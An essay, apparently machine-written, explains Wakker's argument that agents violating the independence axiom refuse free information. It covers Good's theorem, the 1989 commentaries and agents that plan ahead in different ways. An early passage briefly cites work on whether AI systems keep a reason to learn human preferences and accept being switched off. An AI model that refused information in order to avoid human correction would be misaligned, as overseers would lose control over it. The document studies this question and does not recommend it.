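# Negative value of information for agents that violate the independence axiom

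## Lotteries, the independence axiom and the value of free information

In decision theory, the value of information is what an agent expects, before learning something, from choosing after it learns, minus what it expects from choosing now. Information is free if it costs nothing and doesn't change the agent's options or the worth of the outcomes. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under a few further conditions, free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argued that an agent that violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory will sometimes refuse free information.

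Many decision theorists count such refusals against any theory that permits them, since "look before you leap" seems like common sense. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes and disputes several arguments of this kind. The question also matters for artificial agents. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examines a proposal for keeping AI systems under human control that works only if the system has reason to learn what people prefer.

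### Lotteries, mixtures and utility

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. The outcomes can be sums of money, holidays or states of health. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* uses the term for any risky option whose probabilities the decision-maker knows or finds it reasonable to act on. A patient who learns that an operation succeeded in 99% of a million similar cases faces a lottery. A guaranteed outcome is also a lottery, in which that outcome has probability 1.

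The notation A ⪰ B means that the agent finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B. If A ⪰ B but not B ⪰ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between A and B.

Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. Suppose an agent receives lottery A if a die lands on six and lottery C otherwise. This is a mixture of A and C with weights 1/6 and 5/6. The mixing event, here rolling a six, determines which lottery the agent faces. The general form is pA + (1 − p)C, where p is the probability of the mixing event. If A pays 60 or nothing with equal chances and C pays 12 for certain, the die mixture pays 60 with probability 1/12, nothing with probability 1/12, and 12 with probability 5/6.

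That last step assumes that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities. Stefánsson lists this assumption as a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. In Stefánsson's example, £5,000 if a fair coin lands heads three times in a row is worth exactly as much as £5,000 if someone draws the one yellow ball from an urn of eight. People who enjoy or hate gambling may not value the two gambles equally. Wakker doesn't need a separate axiom because he models a lottery as just a probability distribution over prizes, which does not include the number of stages.

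Utility is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how such numbers could be derived. In its example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff gets utility 1. If the person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but the relative distances between the outcomes are not.

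### The axioms

Wakker uses a set of axioms from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen, which differs only in detail from the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. Comparability means that, given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent prefers lottery A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

Continuity requires that if A ≻ B, then for any third lottery C, however bad, mixing a small enough positive probability of C into A leaves the mixture better than B. Some people object to this when C is death and the gain from choosing A over B is ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they have dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

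Independence is the axiom at issue. If one lottery is at least as good as another, it stays so after the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. In the two-way form that Wakker uses, for all lotteries A, B and C and every p above 0 and up to 1:

A ⪰ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ⪰ pB + (1 − p)C.

A person who prefers a weekend at the coast to a weekend in the mountains can enter one of two raffles. In each, one ticket in ten wins a trip and the rest win a mug. The trip is to the coast in the first raffle and to the mountains in the second. Under the independence axiom, this person should prefer the first raffle. The mug is the same in both, and nobody gets it together with a trip, so it gives no reason to rank the trips differently.

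The example relies on the idea that goods can interact only if a person has them together. Wine may be better than beer with one dish and worse with another, so a shopper cannot rank drinks without knowing the menu. Only one branch of a mixture can occur, so the outcomes of different branches cannot interact in this way. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose objections Wakker reviews, replied that this removes one reason for rejecting independence without supplying a reason for accepting it. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because an agent might care about the overall spread of a gamble, which depends on the outcomes in both branches.

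Many people's choices violate the axiom. The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia presents a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the gamble for $2,500. If drawing a ticket from 1 to 34 is the mixing event, the only change is that the third lottery, which is common to both options, now pays nothing instead of $2,400. Under the independence axiom, that change should not affect the ranking.

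An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of utilities. So an agent that satisfies the three axioms other than independence violates independence exactly when no assignment of utilities makes it an expected-utility maximiser.

### Reading a decision tree

A decision tree shows a problem in time order, from left to right. Squares are choice points, where the agent picks a branch. Circles are chance points, where an event outside the agent's control determines the branch. When the agent reaches a choice point, it knows the outcomes of the chance points to the left but not those to the right. Offering an agent information about an event therefore means offering it a tree in which the event's circle comes before the agent's square.

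In Neth's example, a bettor can bet on either of two horses or decline to bet. A bet wins $1 if the chosen horse wins and loses $2 if it does not. Each horse is equally likely to win, so either bet is worth 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 2 = −1/2, and the best choice now is to decline, for 0. But the bettor can first hear an accurate forecast of tomorrow's weather, with rain and sun equally likely. The first horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, and the second has a 3/4 chance in sunshine.

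We solve the tree from right to left. After a forecast of rain, a bet on the first horse is worth 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4, which is better than staying out. After a forecast of sun, a bet on the second horse is also worth 1/4. At the chance point to the left, the average over the two forecasts is therefore 1/4. The first choice is between 1/4 with the forecast and 0 without it, so the forecast is worth 25 cents (counting dollars as utilities). This value is an expectation, and the forecast will still point to the wrong horse one time in four.

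This method requires predicting what the agent will do at the later squares. This is easy for an expected-utility maximiser, because the act it would plan for a branch is also the act it would choose on reaching that branch.

### Good's theorem

A simpler example shows the structure of the general proof. An event E has probability 1/2. Option A pays 10 units of utility if E occurs and 0 otherwise, and option B pays 4 for certain. Each entry below is a payoff multiplied by the probability of its row.

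| | A | B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| E occurs | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| E does not occur | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 7 |

An agent that chooses now must take a whole column. Column A totals 5 and column B totals 4, so it picks A, and choosing now is worth 5. An agent that first learns whether E occurs can pick the larger entry in each row, A in the top row and B in the bottom row, for a total of 5 + 2 = 7. The information is therefore worth 7 − 5 = 2. All of the gain comes from the bottom row, which has probability 1/2 and where the agent now gets a payoff of 4 instead of 0.

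For the general case, let a stand for any available act, s for any state of the world, and e for any result the agent might learn. Define

g(e, a) = Σₛ P(s and e) × u(a, s),

which is the entry in row e and column a of a table like the one above. The agent that chooses now gets the maximum of the sums, maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a). The agent that learns e first will choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on e. That conditional expected utility is g(e, a)/P(e). To value the informed choice in advance, the agent weights each conditional maximum by P(e), which cancels the division, and adds up the results. This gives the sum of the maxima, Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a).

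Now let a* be the best act to choose without the information. It is still available after every result, so in each row maxₐ g(e, a) is at least g(e, a*). Adding up the rows gives

Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a) ≥ Σₑ g(e, a*) = maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a),

and the proof is complete. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, compresses it into a sentence: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent learns, in which case the information could not have changed a sensible decision anyway.

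Good's three-page note answered a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) retells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given that fact and a great deal more. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct, and the puzzle is why a bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well. Torsell traces an earlier version of much the same idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and the philosopher Brian Skyrms found another in two unpublished manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

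The proof uses independence to move from the rows to the total. Swapping a* for a better act within one row improves the whole plan because the plan's worth is a sum over rows. In terms of lotteries, the result e is a mixing event, whatever happens under the other results is the fixed third lottery, and improving the branch under e improves the mixture. An agent that violates independence may welcome the swap once e has happened but dislike the same swap beforehand. Wakker's converse uses this difference, and *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) treats it as well known that information can have negative value outside standard expected utility theory.

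### The theorem's conditions

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies the proof's implicit assumptions. The information must cost no money and take no time or attention. The same acts must be available before and after learning, with the same utilities, and the inquiry must not change the thing it investigates. Skyrms illustrates the last condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry and so uses it up.

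The act of looking can also be evidence, whatever the agent sees. Schwarz describes a reliable predictor who has filled two boxes according to a forecast of whether the agent will look out of the window to see if it is raining. If the forecast was "will look", the black box holds $1 and the white box is empty. If it was "won't look", the white box holds $2 and the black box is empty. An agent that thinks the two forecasts equally likely, and knows it can't change what is in the boxes, does best by not looking and taking the white box, for an expected $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor foresaw this and will take the black box, which it values at only 50 cents before looking. The harm comes from what the act of looking would lead the agent to believe about the boxes, regardless of the weather.

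The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditional probability, so that its new probability for each state is its old probability for that state given what it has learned. And it must be certain that it will then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Skyrms illustrates failures of these two conditions with a prisoner who expects a captor's mindworm to make them believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst available act.

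Neth argues that no rational agent should be certain about its own updating, since a stroke, for example, could disrupt it. Suppose an agent choosing between A and B thinks there is a probability q that it will get the message backwards. If it does, it takes B when E occurs, for 4, and A when E does not occur, for 0, an average of 2. Learning is then worth 7(1 − q) + 2q = 7 − 5q, which is less than the 5 it expects without learning once q exceeds 2/5. That is a high probability of error, but in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* Neth notes that for any chance of faulty updating above zero, there is some decision in which an expected-utility maximiser must decline free information.

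Neth concludes that refusing information does not always indicate a defective decision theory, and names Wakker among those who reason as though it did. This is evidence against "never refuse free information" as a universal rule of rationality, but it does not undermine Wakker's derivation. There, the agent updates correctly and foresees that it will, so any refusal must come from its preferences.

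*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Good's theorem can also fail for agents whose probabilities are imprecise or break down over infinitely many possibilities. Neither problem arises with precise probabilities over a finite list of outcomes.

### Ordinary reasons for not wanting to know

Most of the reasons people avoid information have nothing to do with the independence axiom. Wakker mentions the wish to escape responsibility, the fear of bad news and of acting irrationally out of that fear, and the effort of taking information in. In each case the information has a drawback, or changes how the person feels or behaves afterwards. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reader skips the plot summary of a crime novel because it would make an outcome worse, since the book is less fun when the reader already knows who the villain is.

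In insurance and rivalry, information can do harm because of how other people respond to it. Someone who suspects a hereditary illness may want to buy life cover before taking a genetic test, because an insurer that can ask for the result may afterwards raise the price or refuse to sell, which removes an option the person had before the test. A card player who peeks at the next card gains little if the whole table sees it and folds. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that people can end up worse off because of how others respond when someone acquires information. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would refuse the information in all of these situations. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because one of the theorem's conditions fails.

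Wakker keeps independence and writes such reasons into the description of the problem, as costs or changed outcomes. He requires everything else to stay the same when the information arrives, including the agent's needs and desires, and its beliefs apart from what the information itself implies. He concedes that this can look circular, since a defender of the axiom could answer every apparent violation by claiming that something else had changed. The worry is fair, because a refusal of information is evidence about independence only if the outcomes, and everything the agent cares about in them, were specified before anyone looked at what it chose.

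## Wakker's argument that violating independence leads to refusing free information

Wakker considers an agent that prefers lottery B to lottery A, but reverses its ranking when it can only have them mixed with the same third lottery:

B ≻ A, but pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C.

For example, suppose B is 3,000 for certain, A is an 80% chance of 4,000, C is nothing, and p is 1/4. Mixing B with C gives a 25% chance of 3,000, and mixing A with C gives a 20% chance of 4,000 (1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2). Someone who likes certainty may prefer B to A. But neither mixture is close to certain, so the same person may accept a five-percentage-point lower chance of winning in exchange for the bigger prize.

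We can turn this into a game with a wheel, one quarter of which is green. The agent picks ticket A or ticket B. If the wheel stops on green, ticket B pays 3,000 and ticket A gives an 80% chance of 4,000. Otherwise, both tickets are worthless. Stopping on green is the mixing event. Before picking a ticket, the agent can watch the wheel stop, at no charge. Wakker's argument then has five steps:

1. An agent that picks without watching is choosing between the two mixtures. It prefers the 20% chance of 4,000, so it picks ticket A.
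2. An agent that watches and sees green is choosing between A and B themselves. It prefers the sure 3,000, so it picks ticket B.
3. An agent that watches and doesn't see green has nothing left to choose, because both tickets are worthless.
4. Watching therefore leads to 3,000 on green and nothing otherwise. That is a 25% chance of 3,000, the same lottery as picking ticket B without watching.
5. The agent foresees all this. To the agent, watching amounts to taking ticket B and not watching amounts to taking ticket A. It prefers ticket A, so it declines to watch.

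The agent turns the information down because it knows that seeing it would lead it to make a choice it now wants to avoid, not because it fears what it might see or would update incorrectly.

Wakker offered this argument as a fifth defence of independence, after four that McClennen had collected and rejected. It strengthens one of the four, the commutativity argument, which assumes that an agent should not care whether it chooses before or after a chance event. Allais had already rejected that premise. He held that a person may reasonably care about the whole probability distribution before the event, and that this concern lapses once the event is over. Wakker doesn't need the premise. He lets the agent care about the order and shows that an agent that violates independence strictly prefers to choose first, without knowing the outcome. A defender of Allais would find it harder to justify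 refusing free information than to reject a demand for indifference.

### What the agent would pay to stay ignorant

To put numbers on the refusal, we need a rule that produces the two preferences. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed one that describes how people treat known probabilities. They had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and series of sure amounts, and found that people give low probabilities too much weight and moderate and high ones too little. In their theory, a person multiplies the value of a prize by a decision weight w(p) instead of by the probability p. For gains, the formula with the median exponent from the experiment is

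w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61).

For p = 0.8, the two powers are 0.8^0.61 ≈ 0.873 and 0.2^0.61 ≈ 0.375. Their sum is about 1.247, and raising it to the power 1/0.61 gives about 1.437. So w(0.8) ≈ 0.873/1.437 ≈ 0.607. The same formula gives the other weights. The values below use the unrounded weights and assume linear utility, where each unit of money is worth as much as the last.

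| Lottery | Weight on the prize | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.607 | 2,430 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.291 | 872 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.261 | 1,043 |

The agent prefers 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Choosing without watching is worth 1,043 and choosing after watching is worth 872, so the value of information is 872 − 1,043 = −171.

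Suppose the casino will show the agent the wheel unless the agent agrees to pay a fee f out of any winnings. Staying ignorant then gives the agent a 20% chance of 4,000 − f. The agent will agree if it values this chance at more than 872. The agent breaks even when 0.261 × (4,000 − f) = 872, which gives 4,000 − f ≈ 3,345 and f ≈ 655. The agent would give up almost a sixth of its prize to avoid seeing the wheel, even though seeing it is free.

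The example also works without linear utility. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate is that a gain of x has value x^0.88, so each extra unit of money adds slightly less value than the one before. The two preferences stay the same, and the fee f solves 0.261 × (4,000 − f)^0.88 = 0.291 × 3,000^0.88, which gives f ≈ 605.

An agent that pays the full 655 averages 20% of 3,345, or 669. If it had watched, it would have averaged 25% of 3,000, or 750. An agent that maximises expected money picks ticket A in every case and averages 800. The first agent's lower average does not show that it has harmed itself, because it is not trying to maximise average money. By its own valuation at the time of the choice, paying anything less than 655 is an improvement on watching.

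### The scope of the claim

Wakker claims only that every agent that violates independence would refuse free information in at least one decision. In the wheel example, the refusals are limited to a range of sure amounts. If the sure amount is s instead of 3,000, the agent takes s over the gamble after seeing green when s is above 2,430. Without watching, it prefers ticket A when 0.291 × s is below 1,043, or s is below about 3,588. It refuses to watch only if s lies between those two cut-offs. Below 2,430 it would pick ticket A whether or not it had watched, and above about 3,588 it would always pick ticket B, so watching makes no difference. For an agent that maximises expected money, the two cut-offs coincide at 3,200, so it never refuses.

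Wakker says that any violation can be put in the form the argument needs, although he sets aside cases in which one of the two preferences is an indifference, as similar but more tedious to write out. The familiar violations don't appear to have this form, because they consist of two choices between mixtures, with no direct comparison of A and B. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, 156 money managers considered gambles on the difference between the Dow Jones index's closing values on two successive days. In the first problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a gamble that paid $25,000 if the difference was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The second problem changed only the payoff below 30 points, which became nothing for both options, and 77% preferred the gamble. Fifty-three percent of the managers chose the safe option in the first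 problem and the gamble in the second.

Let the mixing event be a difference of at least 30 points, and ask what one of these managers would choose on learning that it had happened. The options would then be a sure $25,000 and a gamble between nothing and $75,000. If the manager would take the sure amount, this conflicts with the gamble they chose in the second problem, and they should refuse the news before making that choice. If they would take the gamble, it conflicts with the first problem, and they should refuse the news there. Unless the manager is exactly indifferent, one of the two refusals must follow. (The index has no stated probabilities, but Wakker notes that his argument carries over to such cases if we replace independence with its counterpart, the sure-thing principle.)

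Other economists had already found negative values of information in particular alternatives to expected utility theory, such as theories based on regret. Wakker's argument is more general because it doesn't assume a particular formula and covers every strict violation of independence. But it depends on the kind of information. Watching the wheel doesn't reveal whether ticket A's gamble would pay off. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* notes that Edward Schlee later gave a weak condition under which information that removes all uncertainty never has negative value.

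The arrangement of the chance events matters too. In 1989 the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, which had published Wakker's paper, printed three commentaries on it with a reply. In one of them, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel (1989, in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*) observed that Wakker uses one mixing event to settle both mixtures. The formal theory doesn't require this. A 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000 are the same two lotteries even if each ticket has its own wheel.

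With two wheels, the agent in our example would want to watch. Suppose it can see both wheels before picking. If ticket B's wheel stops on green, which has probability 1/4, the agent takes ticket B and gets 3,000. If only ticket A's wheel stops on green, which has probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, it takes ticket A and has an 80% chance of 4,000. Overall it has a 15% chance of 4,000, a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 60% chance of nothing. Tversky and Kahneman's theory values a lottery with several prizes by weighting the chance of getting at least each amount. The agent has a 40% chance of at least 3,000 and a 15% chance of 1,000 more, so the value is

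3,000 × w(0.40) + 1,000 × w(0.15) ≈ 3,000 × 0.370 + 1,000 × 0.227 ≈ 1,337.

This is more than the 1,043 from choosing without the information, so the information now has a positive value of 294. The agent's preferences are the same as before, but the tickets can now win on different occasions, so it is useful to know which one can still win.

Sobel checked each possible ranking of the fixed lottery C and found that, with separate mixing events, Wakker's reasoning still holds only when the agent ranks C strictly between A and B. In that case the informed agent still ends up with exactly the B mixture. Sobel concluded that an agent that violates independence can face information it would refuse, but need not, and suggested that Wakker could be read as claiming only this. Wakker replied that he *should* be read that way. The result therefore stands as an existence claim, because for any strict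 violation one can build a game with a single wheel in which the agent refuses free information.

Sobel also proposed a more provocative version of the game, in which the wheel has already stopped under a cloth and the agent only has to decide whether to lift the cloth. Wakker liked this version and said he had worded his paper to leave room for it, but he thought some readers would object to assigning a probability to something already settled. Refusing to look seems stranger in this version, but the calculation is unchanged because the agent still puts the probability of green at 1/4.

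### Whether the information is really free

Wakker also uses his requirement that the information change nothing else to answer the objection that learning about the mixing event may have effects the tree leaves out. In his reply to the commentaries, he had to apply this requirement to a difficult case.

David Kelsey, an economist then at the Australian National University, imagined learning that he might carry a gene that would kill him at around age 40. A test could tell him whether he had it, but he might decline the test because he would not want to live knowing that he was certain to die early. Kelsey stipulated that the result would not affect his options. He asked whether declining was irrational, and thought Wakker's argument implied that it was.

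Wakker replied that if the test affected no future action and no utility, a person should be indifferent to taking it. But he suspected that in Kelsey's story the utilities before and after the test were different. That seems right, because ten years lived in dread are a different outcome from ten years lived in hope. Since the test changes what the person gets, an expected-utility maximiser could decline it too, so the case doesn't show that Wakker's argument wrongly rules out a reasonable preference.

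One of Kelsey's easier examples was a person who holds a ticket in a multi-stage lottery because the combined odds of winning equal their lucky number. Hearing the result of the first stage would change those odds, so they decline to hear it. Kelsey thought a theory of rational choice could reasonably exclude such behaviour. But the case is closer to a violation of independence than the gene test is, because the ticket-holder cares about a feature of the whole gamble that disappears once part of it is over. An agent that values certainty, or a particular spread of outcomes, also cares about such a feature, but for more respectable reasons.

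Wakker also considered the objection that an agent might welcome information just because it makes the problem easier. After the wheel has stopped, there are fewer possibilities to think about, especially if both tickets have become worthless. This reason for wanting information would have nothing to do with independence, and people's dislike of complicated problems may itself cause some violations of the axiom. Wakker answered by assuming an idealised agent who neither likes nor dislikes analysing decisions. This assumption does not weaken the derivation, but it limits what we can infer from people's behaviour, since a person in a laboratory may accept or refuse information just to avoid mental effort.

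*Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill, 2020) raises a more recent challenge, which involves unknown probabilities. An investor has a stake in a company that is testing its only drug. The drug has a 1/3 chance of performing regularly, and the investor has no idea how the other 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. One position pays $10 million if performance is regular or bad, and the other pays $10 million if it is good or bad. The investor values each position by its worst expected payoff over all the probabilities that the evidence allows, a rule called maxmin expected utility. If we count dollars as utility, the "good or bad" position is worth 2/3 × 10 ≈ $6.7 million. The "regular or bad" position is worth only 1/3 × 10 ≈ $3.3 million, because the chance of bad performance could be zero.

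Now suppose someone offers to tell the investor whether performance is bad. If it is bad, both positions pay. If it isn't, the "good or bad" position pays only if performance is good, and the chance of that could be zero, so the investor switches to "regular or bad". The investor foresees that accepting the news amounts to holding "regular or bad" from the start, and so refuses it, just as Wakker's agent refuses to watch the wheel.

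Hill objects that this calculation uses the same beliefs to evaluate both options. Deciding to receive information tells a person something about what they will later believe, so the decision can change their present beliefs too, if these are to fit with the beliefs they expect to hold. Hill compares this to property insurance, where a buyer should consider how the policy itself changes the probability of damage. On Hill's analysis, an investor whose beliefs fit together in this way will refuse information only if it displaces other information that they expected to receive. For example, an investor who expected to hear whether performance was regular can reasonably refuse a report on bad performance if they think it would come instead.

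This is a good answer for the investor, whose beliefs can shift, but it doesn't seem to help the agent at the wheel. A quarter of the wheel is green whether or not the agent agrees to watch, and watching doesn't displace any other information. The refused information really is free when probabilities are stated, the case Wakker set out to discuss.

### Predicting the later choice

Before publication, referees also objected that the commutativity argument assumes an agent can plan to take a certain ticket on green and then stick to the plan. Sticking to an earlier plan is called dynamic consistency, and Wakker regarded it as more or less equivalent to independence. He wrote that his argument would lose all its force if it relied on dynamic consistency.

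Wakker answered that he makes a weaker assumption, which is that the agent takes ticket B after the wheel stops on green because it prefers B at that moment. At the start, the agent can foresee this choice, but it doesn't have to approve of it. It might well prefer to fix its later choice in advance, so that it could watch the wheel and still end up with ticket A, but it has no way to do this. The argument applies to agents that predict their later choices and treat them as fixed, which decision theorists call sophisticated.

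So Wakker's answer rebuts the charge that he assumed dynamic consistency. But it still requires the agent to have the same preference between A and B after the wheel has stopped on green as it would have if nobody had spun the wheel. The economist Mark Machina attacked this premise in 1989, arguing that an agent can still care about risks it has already borne.

Irving LaValle's commentary discussed what agents that violate independence should do instead of working backwards through a decision tree. LaValle, of Tulane University's business school, had argued with K. R. Wapman in 1986 that such an agent should list every complete strategy at the outset, work out the lottery each one produces, and choose the best. He now saw that this advice implied a negative value for information about the mixing event, and was embarrassed not to have noticed earlier.

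LaValle thought the consequences were grim. Suppose that chance can lead an agent to any one of ten later choice points, each with two options. Working backwards takes ten comparisons of two options, while comparing whole plans means ranking 2^10 = 1,024 strategies. Worse, the agent cannot replace the later part of the tree with a summary value, because what happens there may change its ranking of the first steps. To be sure of its first move, a violator would need a tree that showed everything it cared about in the entire future of the universe. This objection is practical and doesn't show that the preferences are irrational, but it is serious for any agent with limited computing time.

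LaValle also rejected some other decision analysts' view that agents who violate independence ought to prefer choosing after the chance event. He took Wakker's paper as evidence against this view, which puzzled Wakker. Wakker thought his paper showed that agents satisfy independence if they don't prefer to choose before the event. He therefore took the view to imply that agents who violate independence should satisfy it, and he agreed.

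### Triviality and circularity

Kelsey also noticed that the information in Wakker's tree is worth nothing to an expected-utility maximiser. Such an agent ranks A and B the same way before and after the wheel stops, so it picks the same ticket whether or not it watches. Kelsey suggested that perhaps no decision rule gives new information a strictly positive value.

The observation about the tree is correct, and it applies to violators too. An agent that watches ends up with one of the same two mixtures it could have picked without watching, so watching can never make it better off. In this tree, information has zero value for an agent that keeps to the same ranking and negative value for one that reverses it. But Kelsey's wider suggestion is wrong, because the tree is unusual in leaving the agent nothing to choose if the mixing event doesn't happen. When the best act depends on the news,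 as in the earlier example of the weather forecast and the two horses, an expected-utility maximiser gains from listening. Wakker replied that information can be irrelevant to a decision, so he had problems with saying that it is always beneficial, and his own principle is only that free information is never bad.

Wakker told the commentators that he had at first regarded the result as a marginal addition to McClennen's survey, worth about one sentence. He also conceded that "there is triviality in the observation" that an agent will, beforehand, prefer what it prefers beforehand. He said one of his main motives for writing the paper was that he could do it without a single formula.

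The concession is accurate only for the last step of the argument. Once we know that watching amounts to taking ticket B and not watching amounts to taking ticket A, it is trivial that an agent that prefers ticket A won't watch. The earlier step, which translates an offer of information into a choice between two lotteries, is not trivial, because it requires a prediction about what the agent will do after the wheel stops. Critics who want to avoid the conclusion have to attack that step.

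Wakker himself raised a more serious worry, that the argument may look circular. He allowed that readers might prefer to see the paper more as a proposal about how to use the basic terms of decision theory than as a defence of independence. Under that proposal, outcomes and information must be described so that free information is never unwelcome. LaValle sympathised with the worry but assured him that the argument was valid.

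The derivation itself isn't circular. In the wheel example, the outcomes are sums of money, and the agent ranks lotteries by a formula that contains only those sums and their probabilities. Nothing else that affects the ranking can change when the wheel stops, and the agent still refuses the information. The argument can become circular when someone uses it to judge real people, because whoever describes the decision can always add regret or disappointment to the outcomes. LaValle suspected that most temptations to violate independence come from badly defined outcomes, and recommended adding such feelings explicitly. Wakker sympathised, but warned that outcomes described in this much detail may become too unwieldy to use.

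### Turning the argument around

If the derivation is sound, it shows that an agent with certain preferences will refuse free information. To conclude that those preferences are irrational, we also need the premise that it is irrational to refuse free information. Wakker put this premise forward in his conclusion, without deriving it, as something he would like to see in any theory of how people ought to choose. Kelsey found the idea attractive but thought that it should follow from more basic assumptions, and said that nobody had yet proposed any.

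In his 1989 comment, Sobel said that Wakker's insight "challenges the rationality" of people who violate the axiom. But he also thought it should prompt anyone who found such violations reasonable to re-examine the proofs that free information is always welcome. Sobel (2004), in *On Wakker's Critique of Allais–Preferences*, sets out Wakker's argument, repairs what he considers a weak point, and then reverses the argument. He argues that good grounds for the Allais preferences can also make it reasonable to refuse information, and to prefer betting on a proposition before learning whether it is true. To make room for these preferences, Sobel restricts expected utility theory to comparisons between lotteries whose outcomes are "loaded up" and which the agent can compare as alternatives.

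Wakker and Sobel both accept that violating independence leads to refusing free information in some cases. Wakker rejects the violation because he is more confident that refusing is irrational, while Sobel accepts the refusal because he is more confident that the violation can be reasonable. Wakker does not seem to have changed his mind, since Hill quotes him in 1999 as finding the principles of dynamic choice that imply expected utility "normatively imperative", though he called this a personal opinion.

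Sobel's reversal looks plausible for the agent at the wheel. The agent picks ticket A because it considers a 20% chance of 4,000, taken as a whole, the better gamble. If that is a good reason to pick ticket A, it is also a good reason to avoid a procedure that will end with ticket B. A critic who calls the refusal irrational has to explain why the agent should evaluate its options as it will see them after the wheel stops on green rather than as it sees them now.

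## The assumptions about later choices on which the argument rests

The agent at the wheel refuses to watch because of what it expects to do if the wheel stops on green. Four assumptions lie behind the refusal:

- **Reduction:** the agent values a gamble with several stages by its final probabilities alone.
- **Consequentialism:** at each point, the agent chooses by what can still happen and ignores risks already passed. (The ethical theory of the same name is unrelated.)
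- **Foresight:** the agent correctly predicts its later choices.
- **No binding:** the agent cannot fix a later choice in advance.

Wakker states the last two openly, and reduction is built into his definition of a lottery. Consequentialism is the premise that Machina attacked.

Without reduction, the refusal can disappear. Suppose the agent values gambles one stage at a time, replacing each later stage with the sum of money it finds equally good. The gamble that ticket A gives on green is worth 2,430, so before the spin ticket A is worth 0.2907 × 2,430 ≈ 706. Ticket B is still worth 872. The agent picks ticket B whether or not it watches, so it has no reason to refuse. But it values a 20% chance of 4,000 at 1,043 if one spin decides it and at 706 if two do. It must also treat the wheel and the gamble as separate stages even when it doesn't watch. The agents below all accept reduction and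 differ only in how they handle later choices.

### Four agents at the wheel

The four agents have the same decision weights as before, so each would take a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 if offered that choice on its own. We also assume that an agent that is indifferent about watching will watch.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines a naive agent as one that picks the best available plan without asking whether it will later depart from it. The plan "watch, and take ticket A on green" gives the same 20% chance of 4,000 as picking ticket A without watching, so the agent watches. When it sees green, it prefers the sure 3,000 and takes ticket B. A trader could profit from this. The agent might start with ticket B, pay a small fee before the spin to swap it for ticket A, and then, on green, pay up to 570 more to swap back.

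The sophisticated agent is the one in Wakker's argument. It foresees the switch and declines to watch.

A resolute agent evaluates the whole decision tree once, adopts the best plan and carries it out. In the example, it watches, sees green and takes ticket A anyway. McClennen developed this approach in a 1990 book. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that defends violations of the axiom, relies on it.

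*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes the last agent, which also watches and takes ticket A but doesn't need resolve to do so. When it sees green, it still counts the 3/4 chance it had of getting nothing, so it compares the tickets as whole gambles, 1,043 against 872, and prefers ticket A.

| Agent | Watches? | Ticket it ends up with on green | Value of this at the outset | Assumption it lacks |
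|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | B | 872 | Foresight |
| Sophisticated | No | A | 1,043 | None |
| Resolute | Yes | A | 1,043 | No binding |
| Machina's | Yes | A | 1,043 | Consequentialism |

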